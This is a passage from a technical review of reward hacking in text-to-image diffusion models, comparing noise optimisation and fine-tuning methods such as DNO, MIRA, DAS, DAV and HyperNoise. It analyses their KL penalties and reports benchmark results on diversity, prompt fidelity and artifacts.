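p_1(M) = min{ 2 exp(−mM² / 2k), 1 },

which limits the probability that random noise would have an average piece longer than M. (The paper prints "max" here, evidently a slip.) A similar bound, p_2, covers the covariance. DNO then maximises

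r(G(z)) + γ E_Π[ log p_1 + log p_2 ],

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and Π is a random shuffle of the noise array.

Because the penalty averages over random shuffles of the noise array, it depends on which values the array contains but not on where they are. Sorting the array from lowest at the top to highest at the bottom wouldn't change the expected penalty, even though a sampler would almost never draw the sorted array. A high penalty is therefore good evidence that noise is unusual, but unusual noise can also have a low penalty.

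The regulariser still helped in Tang and colleagues' tests. They rewarded brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones, averaging over 1,000 random seeds. The regulariser slowed optimisation slightly but kept the images closer to their prompts throughout. In pairs of images with nearly equal reward, the regularised version was more likely to keep the animal's colour and change the background. Because the rewards were so close, weaker optimisation alone doesn't explain the benefit in those pairs.

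The penalty had a smaller effect when the target was the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 or PickScore. Of these, it helped most clearly with the aesthetic predictor, where it stopped the other two scores from falling without noticeably slowing the rise in the aesthetic score.

Reward hacking could still occur even if the noise stayed perfectly typical, because a gradient can lead from one typical noise array to another whose image the reward model scores too highly. Tang and colleagues distinguish images outside the base distribution from ordinary-looking images that exploit a shortcut in the reward, and their penalty addresses only the first kind.

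### MIRA's evidence against DNO

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested DNO with its regulariser switched on and still found severe hacking. The tests ran 50 iterations per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was the aesthetic score, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the reward gave no incentive to keep the fly. When the reward was darkness, DNO made almost completely black images, and a requested white cat disappeared.

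Their own method, MIRA, adds a penalty meant to keep the distribution of images close to what the original noise would produce. The table gives their results for 45 animal prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each column reports the reward that the method targeted, and times are for one image on an A100 GPU.

| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 | Darkness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
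| Base model | 5.37 | 20.39 | 0.278 | 0.087 | 0.04 min |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 21.37 | 0.321 | 0.353 | 1.64 min |
| DNO | 9.04 | 25.57 | 0.287 | 1.044 | 5 min |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 21.16 | 0.285 | 0.894 | 5 min |

MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28, while best-of-50 raised it by 0.74 in a third of the time. But on darkness, MIRA achieved about 84% of DNO's gain. DNO's HPSv2 score is surprisingly low, below best-of-50's and far below the 0.375 that Kim and colleagues obtained with DNO on the same base model. The prompts differed, but Zhai and colleagues may also have tuned DNO poorly for that reward.

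They then asked 100 volunteers which of two images they would prefer to receive for a given prompt. MIRA won 80.30% of comparisons with DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic score as the target, but only 55.75% on SDXL with HPSv2 as the target. The smaller lead could come from the stronger base model or from a reward that takes the prompt into account, since the researchers changed both at once. Against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo, also with HPSv2, MIRA won 63.35%.

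The 80% figure comes from comparing lightly optimised images, which had an average aesthetic score of 5.65, with heavily optimised ones, which averaged 9.04. It is good evidence that DNO went too far. It doesn't show that MIRA's penalty works better than stopping DNO after a few iterations, because Zhai and colleagues didn't include that comparison in the human study. They acknowledge that stopping earlier would give a better prompt match and a lower reward.

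They also measured how far the images drifted from the base model's. DNO's drift grew substantially over the iterations, while MIRA's stayed near zero. However, they measured drift with the same quantity that MIRA's penalty keeps down. CMMD, a more independent measure, was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA against 900 images from the base model, where lower means closer. Some of MIRA's closeness is to be expected, because it changed the aesthetic score so little.

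As another sign of hacking, Zhai and colleagues report that, with the number of iterations fixed, DNO's aesthetic score rose with more sampling steps while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. But each extra step also gives DNO another noise array to adjust, which could raise the score whether or not the images improved.

### Is best-of-n less hackable?

Zhai and colleagues claim in a schematic diagram that best-of-n is less flexible than noise optimisation and less open to reward hacking, but they report no drift or CMMD figures for best-of-n. They compare MIRA with best-of-n and several particle methods on win rates, although they focus on noise optimisers.

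The win rates give the claim some indirect support. GPT-4o compared images optimised for aesthetics with the base model's images, and it preferred the optimised ones 55.6% of the time for best-of-50, 60.0% for MIRA and 42.2% for DNO. With 45 prompts, the gap between MIRA and best-of-50 is about two images. When MIRA had the same running time as the other methods, it beat best-of-50 in 53.3% of aesthetic comparisons and DAS in 37.8%.

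GPT-4o was told to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and completely black or white images. DNO tends to produce these faults, so the instructions may have counted against it. Best-of-50 also reached much lower aesthetic scores than DNO, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do less damage at the same score.

### What does MIRA's penalty measure?

A tiny change in noise can produce a very different image, and Zhai and colleagues argue that a penalty on noise therefore can't be enough. But DNO's regulariser accepts any array that passes its tests, even one far from the starting noise. A large change in the image isn't necessarily hacking either, since two independent random draws also give different images and both are ordinary. Staying close to one original image is a stricter condition than staying within the base distribution.

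MIRA's intended objective is to minimise

−r(x_0, c) + β KL( p(x_0 | z, c) ‖ p(x_0 | z_0, c) ),

where z_0 is the original noise and z the optimised noise. This makes sense if z is only the starting noise and the later steps still add random noise. Each starting noise then leads to a range of possible images, and a simple upper bound on the divergence exists. The two sampling processes follow the same rules after their first step, so the divergence between their complete paths is

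‖μ_θ(z, c, T) − μ_θ(z_0, c, T)‖² / (2σ_T²).

The divergence between their finished images can't be larger, because an image contains no more information than the path that produced it.

In the experiments, though, MIRA optimises the noise at every step, as DNO does. Once all of that noise is fixed, only one image can come out, so p(x_0 | z, c) puts all its probability on that image. The KL divergence between two such distributions is zero if the images are identical and infinite otherwise, so a finite penalty can't be an upper bound on it when the images differ.

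MIRA actually uses the penalty β(S_0 − S), where

S = Σ_t σ_t² ‖s(x_t | z, c)‖²

and s is the score function, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the noisy array. S_0 is the same sum for the original noise. Zhai and colleagues call this an upper-bound surrogate for the KL divergence and leave its tightness for future work. Their derivation does begin with a valid bound, the divergence between complete paths, but the algorithm doesn't preserve it.

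The path divergence requires comparing the original and optimised distributions along the same path, but MIRA's algorithm computes S_0 once from the original run and S from each new run. This makes S_0 a constant, so the penalty just pushes S upward. The penalty isn't necessarily smallest at the original noise, and it can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values in their drift measurements to sampling error, but the formula allows negative values even without it.

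In their derivation, s is the score of a single Gaussian sampling step, so σ_t²‖s‖² equals the squared length of the added noise. S_0 − S is then the total squared length of the old noise minus that of the new noise, which means the supposed image-space penalty actually acts in noise space. It penalizes shrinking the noise and rewards enlarging it. If the code instead uses the network's estimate of the score, the penalty compares the sizes of the network's noise predictions, and two completely different images could still have the same S.

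This problem doesn't change MIRA's measured results, but those results don't show that controlling the image distribution produced them. The penalty may mainly slow down reward optimization. A larger β lowered the reward and improved the prompt match, as one would expect from almost anything that effectively slows that optimization.

Kim and colleagues use a KL penalty that doesn't have this problem. They change the encoding of the empty prompt from φ to φ′ and leave the sampling noise random, so each step keeps a Gaussian distribution. The divergence at a step is then

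w_t ‖ε̃(x_t, φ′) − ε̃(x_t, φ)‖²,

where ε̃ is the guided noise prediction and w_t a known weight. Both predictions start from the same noisy array. The formula still leaves out one source of drift, because the method also draws three candidates at each step and keeps the highest scorer.

Kim and colleagues' KL penalty is valid but very weak. They multiply the HPSv2 reward by 100 and the KL divergence by 0.002, so a gain of 0.1 in HPSv2 offsets a divergence of 5,000 nats. The penalty also falls to zero after about 87 of the 100 sampling steps. If this method resists hacking better than DNO, it is probably more because it can act only through text encodings, as Kim and colleagues emphasise, than because of the KL penalty.

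### Fine texture and a search without gradients

DNO can also exploit the reward through fine texture. Ye and colleagues ran it on SDXL with PickScore as the target and inspected the images every five steps. Over 30 steps, unnatural noise patterns appeared in the detailed areas, and the pictures eventually broke down. In four of the examples, PickScore rose from 21.8–23.5 to 25.1–26.8.

They attribute this to reward models being too sensitive to fine detail. Small texture changes then raise the score faster than better composition does, which fits the earlier finding that held-out scores tend to fall as the reward becomes sharper. The only evidence is example pictures and their PickScores. They did not report held-out scores for DNO or measure which frequencies it changed.

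Another finding by Ye and colleagues complicates this explanation. They calculated how much a small change in the starting noise affects the finished image, and predicted that the effect falls as a power of the change's spatial frequency. They confirmed the trend on SDXL with 100 prompts. Coarse changes altered the structure of the image, while equally large fine changes had little visible effect. This suggests that DNO could hardly create strong textures by adding fine patterns to the starting noise. The textures more likely come from the fresh noise that DNO adjusts at later steps, which the analysis doesn't cover.

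Their alternative, Spectral Evolution Search, evolves only coarse patterns in the starting noise, by default one number in 256. It also uses no gradient and doesn't change any noise added later. Any of these restrictions could explain why its images look more natural than DNO's, but the researchers didn't separately test how each one affects hacking.

They tested which part of the noise was best to search for raising the aesthetic score on SDXL. With 200 candidates, searching the coarse patterns reached 6.49, all the noise 5.96, and only the finer patterns 5.84, compared with an average of about 5.2 without search. Searching the finer patterns therefore still raised the score, though less efficiently. These figures measure only the target reward, so they can't show whether freezing the finer patterns prevents exploits.

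To check for reward hacking, Ye and colleagues targeted each of five rewards in turn and scored the images on the other four. Spectral Evolution Search generally beat the other searches on the rewards it hadn't targeted. This suggests that its gains weren't specific to one reward model, but four of the five rewards depend on CLIP and may share errors. The comparison didn't include DNO, which the researchers had left out of their main baselines after seeing that its image quality was unstable.

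Spectral Evolution Search also optimized the reward less strongly. With 200 complete images per prompt, it raised SDXL's average PickScore from 21.2 to 24.0, whereas DNO passed 25 within 30 steps in the examples above. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough.

More computation would increase that pressure, because each round moves the search further from ordinary noise. The search's aesthetic score kept rising between 200 and 1,000 candidates, while the score for best-of-n levelled off. Ye and colleagues plot only the aesthetic score for those longer runs.

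## Do fine-tuning and search produce the same artifacts?

Fine-tuning and search share many faults, especially those the reward directly favours. For example, a reward for small files led both DDPO and noise trajectory search to remove or blur detail. The two approaches differ most clearly in variety. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, ran DRaFT and the search method DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and both reached the same average aesthetic score. DRaFT's images became much more alike, while DAS's stayed as varied as the base model's.

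The table below groups methods by whether they change the weights or the noise, and by whether they use the reward's values (as in DDPO and best-of-n) or its gradient (as in DRaFT and DNO).

### Which faults appear where

In the table, "measured" means researchers reported numbers for a fault, and "pictures" means they only showed or described example images. "Not looked for" means none of the table's source studies tested for the fault.

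| Fault | Weights, reward values | Weights, reward gradients | Noise, reward values | Noise, reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or fine texture | Pictures: noise under a large-file reward, stripes with DanceGRPO | Pictures: dense texture when the reward favoured images that JPEG reproduces badly | Not looked for | Pictures: noise patterns with DNO on PickScore |
| Oversaturated colours | Pictures: late in GRPO training | Pictures: more colourful, less photographic images after HPSv2 training | Not looked for | Pictures: vivid colours with DNO |
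| Style drift | Pictures: drawings and cartoons with DDPO | Pictures: one painted style, unrequested detail | Pictures: a photograph became cartoon-like under a small-file reward | Measured only as overall distance from the base model's images |
| Lost prompt content | Measured: GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.52 after training on written text | Measured: ImageReward fell from 0.90 to 0.19 with DRaFT | Measured: texture accuracy fell 7% when selecting for aesthetics | Measured: weaker prompt match in DNO's brightness tests. Pictures: a missing fly |
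| Writing that fools the scorer | Pictures: misspelt numbers with DDPO | Not looked for | Not looked for | Not looked for |
| Diversity collapse | Measured: LPIPS fell from 0.65 to 0.48 with DDPO | Measured: LPIPS fell from 0.65 to 0.46 with DRaFT | Measured: less variety on ImageNet at large budgets | Measured for DAS only: no fall |

Prompt content is lost in all four groups. This makes sense because, when a reward ignores part of the prompt, preserving that part doesn't raise the score under any method.

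Writing that fools the scorer appears only in the fine-tuning results, probably because of which rewards researchers tried. The reward that DDPO exploited this way was based on LLaVA's written descriptions of images. It had no readily available gradient, so DRaFT and DNO couldn't have used it directly. Best-of-n could have used it, and might have selected images with such writing whenever the base model produced them.

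The only evidence for the first two rows is pictures that the researchers chose. These pictures show that a fault can happen, but not whether it happens more often with one method than another.

### Does access to gradients explain the texture?

In the DDPO and DRaFT experiments, the choice of reward explains the texture faults better than the use of reward gradients does. If reward gradients caused the faults, DRaFT and DNO would show them and DDPO would not. But DDPO produced high-frequency noise without reward gradients, under a reward for large file size, which noise increases. DRaFT produced dense texture under a closely related reward.

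DanceGRPO's stripes are harder to explain this way. Like DDPO, DanceGRPO uses only reward values, and its training rewards, object accuracy and written text, don't favour stripes. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage in such runs to a clipping rule that failed to restrain the updates. An optimiser can therefore create patterns that the reward doesn't favour, even without using the reward's gradient.

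The evidence better fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which gradients let search with frozen weights reach textures that selection would almost never find, such as DNO's noise patterns on PickScore. Fine-tuning depends less on gradients to reach such textures, because DDPO's small weight changes add up.

Whether gradients cause visible damage depends on how far a method follows them and what it does to correct the result.

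### Two comparisons that measured only the target

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with universal guidance, a search method that uses gradients. At each denoising step, universal guidance predicts the finished image, scores the prediction, and uses the gradient to nudge the half-finished image toward a higher score. Black and colleagues took its recommended settings for style transfer and substituted the LAION aesthetic predictor. They then scored 50 images of a wolf from each method:

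| Method | Aesthetic score, with one standard error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.95 ± 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 ± 0.05 |
| DDPO after 20,000 reward queries | 6.63 ± 0.03 |

DDPO gained 0.68 points and universal guidance gained 0.19. Universal guidance also took almost two minutes per image on an A100 GPU, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model. The guidance wasn't tuned for this reward, so a stronger setting might have raised the score further. The test had no held-out reward and no check for artifacts, so it can't show which method did more damage. It does show that a method that applies the reward's gradient weakly can gain less than one that uses only reward values.

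Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with two search methods, best-of-16 and their version of DOODL, on the HPSv2 benchmark, starting from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their DOODL updated the starting noise 20 times and restored it to its usual length after each update, which made generation about 60 times slower. Both search methods scored lower than DRaFT-LV, which reached 0.3536.

The methods used very different amounts of computation. DRaFT-LV trained for 10,000 updates on 16 images each, or 160,000 images, and afterwards needed only the normal amount of computation to generate an image. Best-of-16 would need 160,000 samples to produce 10,000 finished images. Clark and colleagues compared the two search methods with DRaFT only on HPSv2, the reward that all three were optimising. A method that exploits HPSv2 more thoroughly would also rank higher, so the result measures optimisation strength rather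 than image quality.

### How DAS restrains the gradient

Sunwoo Kim, Minkyu Kim and Dongmin Park introduced DAS in 2025 to align diffusion models at inference time without over-optimising the reward. It is a particle method like Feynman–Kac steering, but it also uses the reward's gradient to guide each particle's next step.

At each step, DAS predicts a particle's finished image, x̂_0, and computes the gradient of its score. It then shifts the mean of the next denoising step by

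δ_t = (λ_t σ_t² / β) ∇r(x̂_0(x_t)),

and draws the next array from the shifted Gaussian. As in the reward-tilted target, β is the price of one nat of KL divergence. The factor λ_t introduces the reward gradually. After s steps it equals (1 + γ)^s − 1, and Lee and colleagues set γ to 0.014 for a 50-step run. The factor is then 0.014 after the first step, 0.42 halfway through and 1 at the end. The unreliable early predictions therefore have little influence.

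DAS next weights the particles and resamples them. In Sequential Monte Carlo generally, as *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains, the weights come from potential functions that usually approximate the soft value function. DAS also has to correct for having moved the particles with a gradient. It does this by including the ratio

p_base(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_shifted(x_{t−1} | x_t)

in each particle's weight. The logarithm of this ratio averages −‖δ_t‖² / (2σ_t²), which is minus the KL divergence between the shifted step and the original one. DAS therefore charges a particle for how far the gradient moved it. If the score rises as much as the gradient predicted, the gain is on average about twice the charge. If it rises by less than half as much, the particle tends to lose weight and disappear. Unregularised DNO has no such charge and keeps climbing as long as the score rises.

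Resampling in DAS compares particles only with one another, so it can't correct the problem if the gradient carries them all toward the same exploit. DAS also relies on the reward model's scores, so at a low β even a perfect version could return many flawed images.

### DRaFT and DAS at the same score

Lee and colleagues compared DAS with DDPO, TDPO and DRaFT, using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the target. They also tested their own method, DAV, which searches for high-scoring images and then trains the weights on them. DAV-KL adds a KL penalty to the training.

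The figures are based on 32 images for each of 40 animal prompts. The LPIPS figure is the average distance between images across all prompts, so it falls if different animals start to look alike. ImageReward is the held-out reward. The figures are averages over three runs, except for the 100-epoch DDPO result and the two-candidate version of DAV-KL.

| Method | What it changes | Aesthetic score (target) | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
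|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | nothing | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO, 100 epochs | weights | 6.08 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| DDPO, 400 epochs | weights | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | weights | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | weights | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | noise | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV-KL, two candidates per step | weights | 7.11 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| DAV-KL, four candidates per step | weights | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
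| DAV | weights | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL with search | weights and noise | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| DAV with search | weights and noise | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

DRaFT and DAS both reached a score of 7.22. DRaFT lost almost a third of the base model's LPIPS diversity and most of its ImageReward score, while DAS kept the diversity and raised ImageReward. Both methods used reward gradients, so access to gradients can't explain the difference.

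The diversity gap is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.04 for DRaFT and 0.01 for DAS. The size of the ImageReward gap is less certain, because DRaFT's standard deviation on that metric was 0.64. Lee and colleagues developed neither method, which makes bias less likely. However, DRaFT's original code isn't public, so they built their version from AlignProp's code. They also reported the last checkpoint before DRaFT collapsed, after about 40 epochs. More careful training might have reached the same score with less damage.

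Earlier comparisons disagreed about TDPO. In these runs, TDPO kept more of the ImageReward score than DDPO, as Zhang and colleagues had found, but lost more diversity, as Yan and colleagues had found. DDPO's ImageReward varied so much between runs (standard deviation 1.01) that the difference in ImageReward could easily be due to chance.

### Why unequal gains mislead

The tie between DRaFT and DAS at 7.22 appears to be a coincidence, since Lee and colleagues didn't set out to match their scores. In most comparisons the scores differ, and the method that pushes the target score further tends to look more prone to hacking, even if the other would do just as much damage at the same score.

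DDPO's training run shows how large this effect can be. After 100 epochs, DDPO had gained 0.68 points, its diversity had barely changed, and its ImageReward score was slightly above the base model's. After 400 epochs, it looked destructive. DDPO gained the same 0.68 points in the universal guidance comparison, so it may have done little damage there too, although the base model and prompts were different.

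A fair comparison needs held-out scores at several levels of the target reward. Dividing the drop in held-out scores by the gain in target reward isn't enough, because the drop can accelerate. Between epochs 100 and 300, DDPO's aesthetic score, the target, rose from 6.08 to 6.70, while ImageReward, which was held out, fell from 0.96 to 0.67. Over the next 100 epochs, the aesthetic score rose by only 0.14 while ImageReward fell by another 0.39.

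Even when two methods reach the same average target score, one might improve every image slightly while the other greatly improves a few. The methods also use computation at different stages. Lee and colleagues trained DRaFT in 1.7 GPU-hours and could then generate images at the ordinary speed, whereas DAS needs extra computation for every image.

### What happens when search trains the weights?

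DAV makes it possible to separate the effects of searching from the effects of changing the weights. Each round has two parts. In the search part, the current model draws four candidates at every denoising step, with the reward's gradient shifting the Gaussian from which they come. It keeps one at random, with probabilities that favour high predicted rewards and include the same sort of correction as in DAS. In the training part, DAV adjusts the weights to make the chosen paths more likely, by minimising

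−Σ_t log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t).

The next search starts from the updated model.

DAV's objective minimises KL(found‖model), the divergence of the paths that search found from the model. KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(model‖target). If a target contains two equally common styles and the model keeps only one, the reinforcement-learning divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. DAV's divergence is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to half of what search found. DAV therefore penalises the loss of variety more strongly, but only the variety that its search still finds.

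DAV can still drift a long way. Each search tilts the current model toward the reward, and training then makes the tilted results the new starting point. If every round reached its target exactly, the model after K rounds would follow

p_K(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(K·r(x)/β).

In practice, DAV makes only one weight update per round and reaches the target approximately, but the tilts can still add up. When Lee and colleagues instead started every search from the original model's target, training did not raise the aesthetic score.

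DAV-KL with two candidates per step scored 7.11 on the target, close to DRaFT and DAS. Its ImageReward score was 1.11, similar to DAS's 1.07 and far above DRaFT's 0.19, so changing the weights doesn't have to destroy prompt content. DAV-KL's diversity of 0.58 lies between DRaFT's 0.46 and DAS's 0.65, so it still lost some diversity even with training on search results and a KL penalty.

The penalty can't account for all of DAV-KL's advantage over DRaFT, because DAV without the penalty also beat DRaFT on the target, diversity and ImageReward. DAV's training objective and its use of search must have helped, although the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

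The last two rows of the table give the best evidence that variety is lost during training. Applying search to the trained DAV model raised the aesthetic score from 8.04 to 9.18 and left diversity at 0.53. Applying it to DAV-KL raised the score from 6.99 to 8.66 and left diversity at 0.58. DAS had likewise raised the original model's score from 5.40 to 7.22 and left diversity at 0.65. In all three cases, search added more than a point to the aesthetic score without measurably reducing variety across images.

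Other tests with DAV fit this pattern. Lee and colleagues found that too many training updates per round made images less faithful to their prompts and less diverse. Using many more search candidates had little overall effect but could lower ImageReward and CLIPScore. Stronger search can therefore pass on faults in prompt content even if it doesn't make the images more alike.

The timing of the reward also matters. DAV discounts the predicted reward at early denoising steps, much as DAS introduces its reward gradually. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its full value. At 0.95 it counts for about 8%, and Lee and colleagues found that this setting led to over-optimisation. A search that gives early predictions too much weight can therefore train the model to repeat the search's mistakes.

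They also trained DAV-KL and DDPO on file size, this time without reward gradients. Under the small-file reward, DAV-KL kept little more than the core parts of the animals, while DDPO left unnecessary background texture. Under the large-file reward, DAV-KL kept the animals recognisable more often than DDPO did, even though it reached a higher reward. These are only example pictures, but they show that the same reward can produce different faults even when both methods change the weights and use only reward values.

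### Does search always preserve variety?

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that it doesn't. They used a diffusion model that generates 200-letter DNA sequences and rewarded high predicted activity as an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity. A separate classifier predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in a cell. They also compared how often three-letter strings appeared in the generated sequences and in the most active real enhancers, and measured diversity by the average number of edits needed to turn one generated sequence into another.

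| Method | What it changes | Predicted activity | Predicted accessibility | Match to active enhancers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | nothing | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 111.6 |
| DDPO | weights | 7.51 | 0.129 | 0.287 | 49.1 |
| DRAKES, which uses reward gradients | weights | 6.05 | 0.784 | 0.229 | 90.4 |
| DAV | weights | 7.71 | 0.552 | 0.397 | 87.9 |
| SVDD | sampling | 5.06 | 0.244 | 0.675 | 64.7 |
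| SGDD, stronger setting | sampling | 8.77 | 0.223 | 0.090 | 109.9 |

SVDD, a search method that keeps the model's weights frozen, still lost more than 40% of the base model's diversity. SGDD, another search method, kept nearly all of it and reached higher predicted activity than DDPO, but its sequences had low predicted accessibility and hardly resembled active enhancers. This looks like reward hacking without diversity collapse, which measuring only diversity would have missed.

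DNA models differ from image models in many ways, and these sequences were generated without prompts. Still, the results show that the reward can be exploited even when variety is preserved, and that frozen weights don't always protect variety. Ma and colleagues also saw large searches on ImageNet collapse toward a few types of image.

### Do faults follow the reward or the place where it acts?

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a network to do the job of noise optimisation. Instead of repeating a search for every image, their method, HyperNoise, learns a function f that looks at the starting noise and the prompt and predicts a useful change to the noise. The image generator's own weights stay frozen. For starting noise z and generator g, the training loss is

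½‖f(z)‖² − r(g(z + f(z))).

The first term discourages large changes to the noise, and the second encourages a higher reward. The first term approximates the KL divergence between the adjusted noise and ordinary Gaussian noise. Passing both kinds of noise through the same generator can't increase this divergence, so limiting the true divergence in noise space also limits how far the distribution of images can move from the base model's.

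The approximation is most accurate when f changes slowly from one noise array to another. It omits terms that penalize moving different arrays closer together. If f moved every array 90% of the way to zero, for example, the penalty would be 0.41 nats per number, while the true divergence would be 1.81. The penalty is therefore less sensitive to lost variety than an exact KL penalty would be, though 0.41 nats for every number in a large array is still substantial.

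As a simple test, Eyring and colleagues rewarded redness, the red channel's intensity minus the average of green and blue. They used SANA-Sprint, a generator that can make an image in one step. Direct fine-tuning with LoRA made the images redder, but they stopped looking like normal images and their ImageReward scores fell sharply. HyperNoise also increased redness, without a large fall in ImageReward. Both methods used the gradient of the same reward, so the damage didn't come from the reward or its gradient alone.

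They then used a mix of ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore, and tested prompt fidelity with GenEval, which wasn't part of the reward:

| SANA-Sprint | What it changes | GenEval, one step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | nothing | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | generator weights | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| HyperNoise | noise, through a trained network | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
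| Best-of-n | noise, chosen for each image | 0.79 | – | – |
| ReNO | noise, optimised for each image | 0.81 | – | – |

Fine-tuning lowered the GenEval score, while all three ways of changing the noise raised it. ReNO scored highest, even though it follows the reward's gradient separately for each image. This is further evidence that following gradients doesn't necessarily remove prompt content from images, at least with a mix of rewards that depend on the prompt. But GenEval doesn't check for unnatural textures or lost variety, so ReNO could still have caused either.

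The fine-tuned model also got worse as it took more denoising steps, while the base model got better. Errors may build up in the fine-tuned model because its altered weights are used at every step, whereas HyperNoise changes the starting noise once. Alternatively, training with one-step generation may have left the weights poorly suited to multi-step generation.

These results seem to favour changing the noise, but the difference could also come from the penalty or from how far each method pushed the reward. HyperNoise had a penalty on its changes and the LoRA baseline apparently did not. Eyring and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as impractical for fine-tuning one-step generators. They also don't compare the methods at matching reward gains on GenEval. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DAV changed the weights and still kept ImageReward at the base model's level, which suggests that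 the choice between noise and weights isn't the whole explanation.

### How a fault reaches new prompts

Fine-tuning a model on images of wolves can change its later images of toasters, because both use the same weights. A search that changes only the noise for a wolf image has no effect on later images. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a model to raise its HPSv2 score using only 45 animal prompts, and found that the learned style carried over to other subjects. When Black and colleagues trained a model to match its prompts more closely, the improvement extended to new activities such as taking an exam. A reward exploit can spread to other prompts in the same way.

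Search can also produce the same fault across many prompts without changing the model's weights. If the aesthetic predictor scores paintings above other styles for every animal, separate searches for a wolf and a horse may both return paintings. Unlike fine-tuning, search leaves the model's behaviour on other prompts unchanged.

In HyperNoise, the weights shared across prompts belong to a separate network that changes the noise, while the image generator stays fixed. Eyring and colleagues trained this network on about 70,000 prompts, none of which appeared in GenEval, and it still improved the GenEval score, so the changes it had learned worked on new prompts. If the network learned an exploit during training, that exploit could carry over to new prompts in the same way.

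## How well do KL penalties and early stopping restrain fine-tuning?

A fault learned in fine-tuning can spread to later prompts, so developers try to limit how far training moves the model. A KL penalty does this throughout training, while early stopping ends the run before the images deteriorate. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty achieves anything that early stopping doesn't. Other methods move the model back toward the base model after training, which takes much less compute than repeating the run with a different penalty.

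### From denoising steps to a penalty

Ideally, the KL penalty would measure how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution of finished images, but that distribution has no practical formula. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) therefore penalises changes to the whole path from noise to image. Apart from this penalty, DPOK (diffusion policy optimisation with KL regularisation) is a policy-gradient method much like DDPO.

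The probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise times the probability of each denoising step. Fine-tuning leaves the distribution of starting noise unchanged, so that factor cancels when we divide one model's path probability by the other's. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum over steps, which gives

KL(paths) = Σ_t E[ KL( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_base(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ) ].

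The average runs over the half-denoised arrays x_t that the fine-tuned model produces. At each step, both models draw from Gaussians with the same variance σ_t², so only the means can differ. Suppose x comes from the fine-tuned model's Gaussian and contains d numbers. Its average squared distance from μ_θ is dσ_t², and its average squared distance from μ_base is dσ_t² + ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖². The KL divergence of the step is the difference between these two, divided by 2σ_t²:

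KL_t = ‖μ_θ(x_t, c, t) − μ_base(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²).

Training code can compute this by running both networks on the same noisy array.

Fan and colleagues prove that the sum over steps is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. One way to see this is to split the path divergence differently:

KL(paths) = KL(images) + E[ KL(paths that end in the same image) ].

The last term can't be negative, so the distribution of images can't have changed more than the distribution of paths. A small sum therefore guarantees that the distribution of images has changed little, but the sum can also be large when the model produces much the same images by different paths.

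The KL sum is also a poor guide to visible damage. If fine-tuning shifts each of the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent by 1% of σ_t at one step, that step adds 0.82 nats to the sum. Fifty such steps add 41 nats, whereas losing nine tenths of the base model's output can add as little as 2.3 nats.

Fan and colleagues also leave out part of the penalty's gradient to save computation. The omitted part accounts for how each step changes the arrays that later steps receive. Without it, training pushes the model to stay close to the base on the arrays it receives, but doesn't push early steps away from producing arrays where the two models differ more.

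### How the penalty treats early and late steps

For flow models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set the noise level at time t to σ_t = a·√(t/(1−t)), where t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the image. Substituting this into their formula for the penalty gives

KL_t = (Δt/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ((1−t)/t) · ‖v_θ − v_base‖²,

where v is the direction that the network predicts and Δt is the step length. The factor (1−t)/t is 9 at t = 0.1 and 1/9 at t = 0.9. The same change in the predicted direction therefore costs 81 times as much near the end of denoising, when the model settles fine detail, as near the beginning, when it settles the layout.

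The KL penalty's strength relative to the reward also changes during training, because GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group but doesn't rescale the penalty. In units of the original reward, the penalty per nat is therefore β times that standard deviation, so it weakens as the scores in a group become more alike.

### What a noise-free sampler loses

As a approaches zero in the formula above, the penalty for any change grows without limit. DRaFT normally uses a sampler that adds no noise, so it needs a substitute for this penalty.

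Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add this term to DRaFT's objective:

λ Σ_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_base(x_t, c)‖².

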